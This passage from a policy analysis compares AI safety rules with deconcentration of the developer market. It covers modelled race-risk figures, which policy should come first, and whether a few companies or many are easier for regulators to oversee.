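The table applies these figures to the four combinations. "Evidence" marks entries that describe the present market or follow from what happened in other industries. "Model" marks entries that come from Gan's calculations, and "argument" marks entries that rest on reasoning alone.

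| Policy | Serious American developers | Risk of catastrophe from racing in Gan's model | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak floor, no deconcentration | About seven, with three leading (evidence) | 75% with three leaders (model) | High (evidence) |
| Weak floor, deconcentration | Perhaps ten or more (argument) | 81% with four or five leaders (model) | Lower (argument) |
| Strict floor, no deconcentration | Perhaps four to six (direction from evidence on drugs and cement, numbers from argument) | 54% with three leaders, less with two (model) | Highest (argument) |
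| Strict floor, deconcentration | Four to ten, depending on whether newcomers can pay (argument) | 54% with four or five leaders (calculated from the model) | Lower if newcomers survive, otherwise as high as under a strict floor alone (argument) |

More developers usually race harder in this model, but the risk in the bottom row stays at 54%. Under the strict floor, three developers already put all their remaining 75% of computing into making AI more capable and leave none for customers, so a fourth cannot push that share higher. This assumes that the industry's total danger depends on how fast developers go, not on how many there are. If each additional developer also brought its own danger, the risk could reach 64% with four developers and 72% with five, still slightly below the 75% for three developers under a weak floor.

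In this model, a government could add one or two leading developers and still reduce the danger, as long as all of them met the strict floor. The percentages are more useful for comparing policies than for judging how dangerous any one policy is. They are not forecasts, because the 75% starting point is an assumption and the developers in Gan's model are all alike.

The result also depends on the type of floor. Gan's floor takes the same share of every developer's computing, so it does not burden small developers more than large ones. A floor made up of fixed costs could drive out the newcomers, leading to the third row instead of the fourth. The risk of catastrophe would still be lower than under a weak floor, but the government would have failed to spread power.

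Newcomers can survive in a market without making it much less concentrated, as Britain's new banks did. Ten AI developers would not spread power very far if seven of them had hardly any customers.

Gan finds one way of spreading knowledge that would slow the race. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and the risk would fall to about 6%, as low as under a common limit on research. But real open-weight releases come months late and often leave out the training methods, and foreign developers outside the arrangement can use whatever is published. Narechania and Sitaraman add that open models still depend on the large companies' chips and cloud services.

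### Which policy should come first

If strict safety rules come before competition policy, newcomers must pay for compliance while large companies still have their advantage in computing. Some potential challengers may never open, and the surviving companies will have had longer to gain political influence by the time the government turns to competition. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that this is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators know too little about a technology when it is young and face too powerful an industry once they understand it.

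If policies to spread out AI development come first, more developers race for some time without strict safety rules. Some harm from that period may be permanent, for instance if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model. Companies that have just lost a cloud partner may also be at their weakest when the safety rules take effect.

Strict safety rules will probably take effect before policies to spread out AI development unless legislators plan otherwise. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, while breaking up a large company can take years of litigation. In the meantime, compliance costs could keep smaller developers out. Legislators could avoid most of this problem by immediately requiring only tests and incident reports, which cost little compared with training a frontier model. The strictest security rules could begin once smaller developers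 can rent secure computing on fair terms. The delay would leave some models easier to steal, so it makes sense only if it is short or if the most dangerous models have to meet the security rules from the start.

Narechania and Sitaraman recognize that safety duties can create a barrier to entry, for example if everyone who uses cloud computing or models needs a license. They present changes to market structure as a complement to rules about conduct. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, propose a single new agency for safety testing, competition and data protection. It could notice that a planned security rule would drive out the companies its competition staff were trying to help. It might also relax a necessary rule to keep those companies in business.

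### Is it easier to regulate three companies or thirty?

A regulator with 36 inspectors could assign 12 to each of three companies, but only about one to each of thirty. The larger teams would understand each company's systems better and be harder to mislead. However, a regulator with thirty companies can compare them. If 29 finish a test on time, the last one can hardly claim that the test is impossible.

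A small group of companies can pressure a regulator more easily than a large one. Suppose weakening a rule would save the industry $90 million and a lobbying campaign costs $10 million. With three equal companies, each would save $30 million, so any of them would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign. With thirty, each would save only $3 million, so they would have to find a way to share the cost. Trade associations often, but not always, solve that problem.

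With only three companies, the regulator also depends more on each one. If a third of the country's hospitals use one company's models, an order to withdraw those models could harm patients, and the company knows this. Inspectors who hope to work in the industry have only three possible employers and may not want to offend any of them.

Forethought adds that if there were fewer AI projects, each would have closer ties to the government, because senior officials have limited time and could give each project more of it. Recent events show how such ties can work. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, while the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. The government stopped a leading company quickly, but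 outsiders could not easily judge whether the companies had made their models safer or had offered something else in return. Officials could hardly negotiate privately with thirty companies, and would have more reason to write a general rule.

Having many companies does not guarantee good regulation either. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokers, yet Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, sees little evidence that FINRA polices them adequately, even under SEC supervision. No study seems to isolate how the number of companies affects a regulator's independence. Their market shares may matter more than their number. If three of thirty developers earn nearly all the industry's revenue, they can pay for most of the lobbying and offer most of the jobs, so a regulator may depend on them almost as much as if they were the only three.
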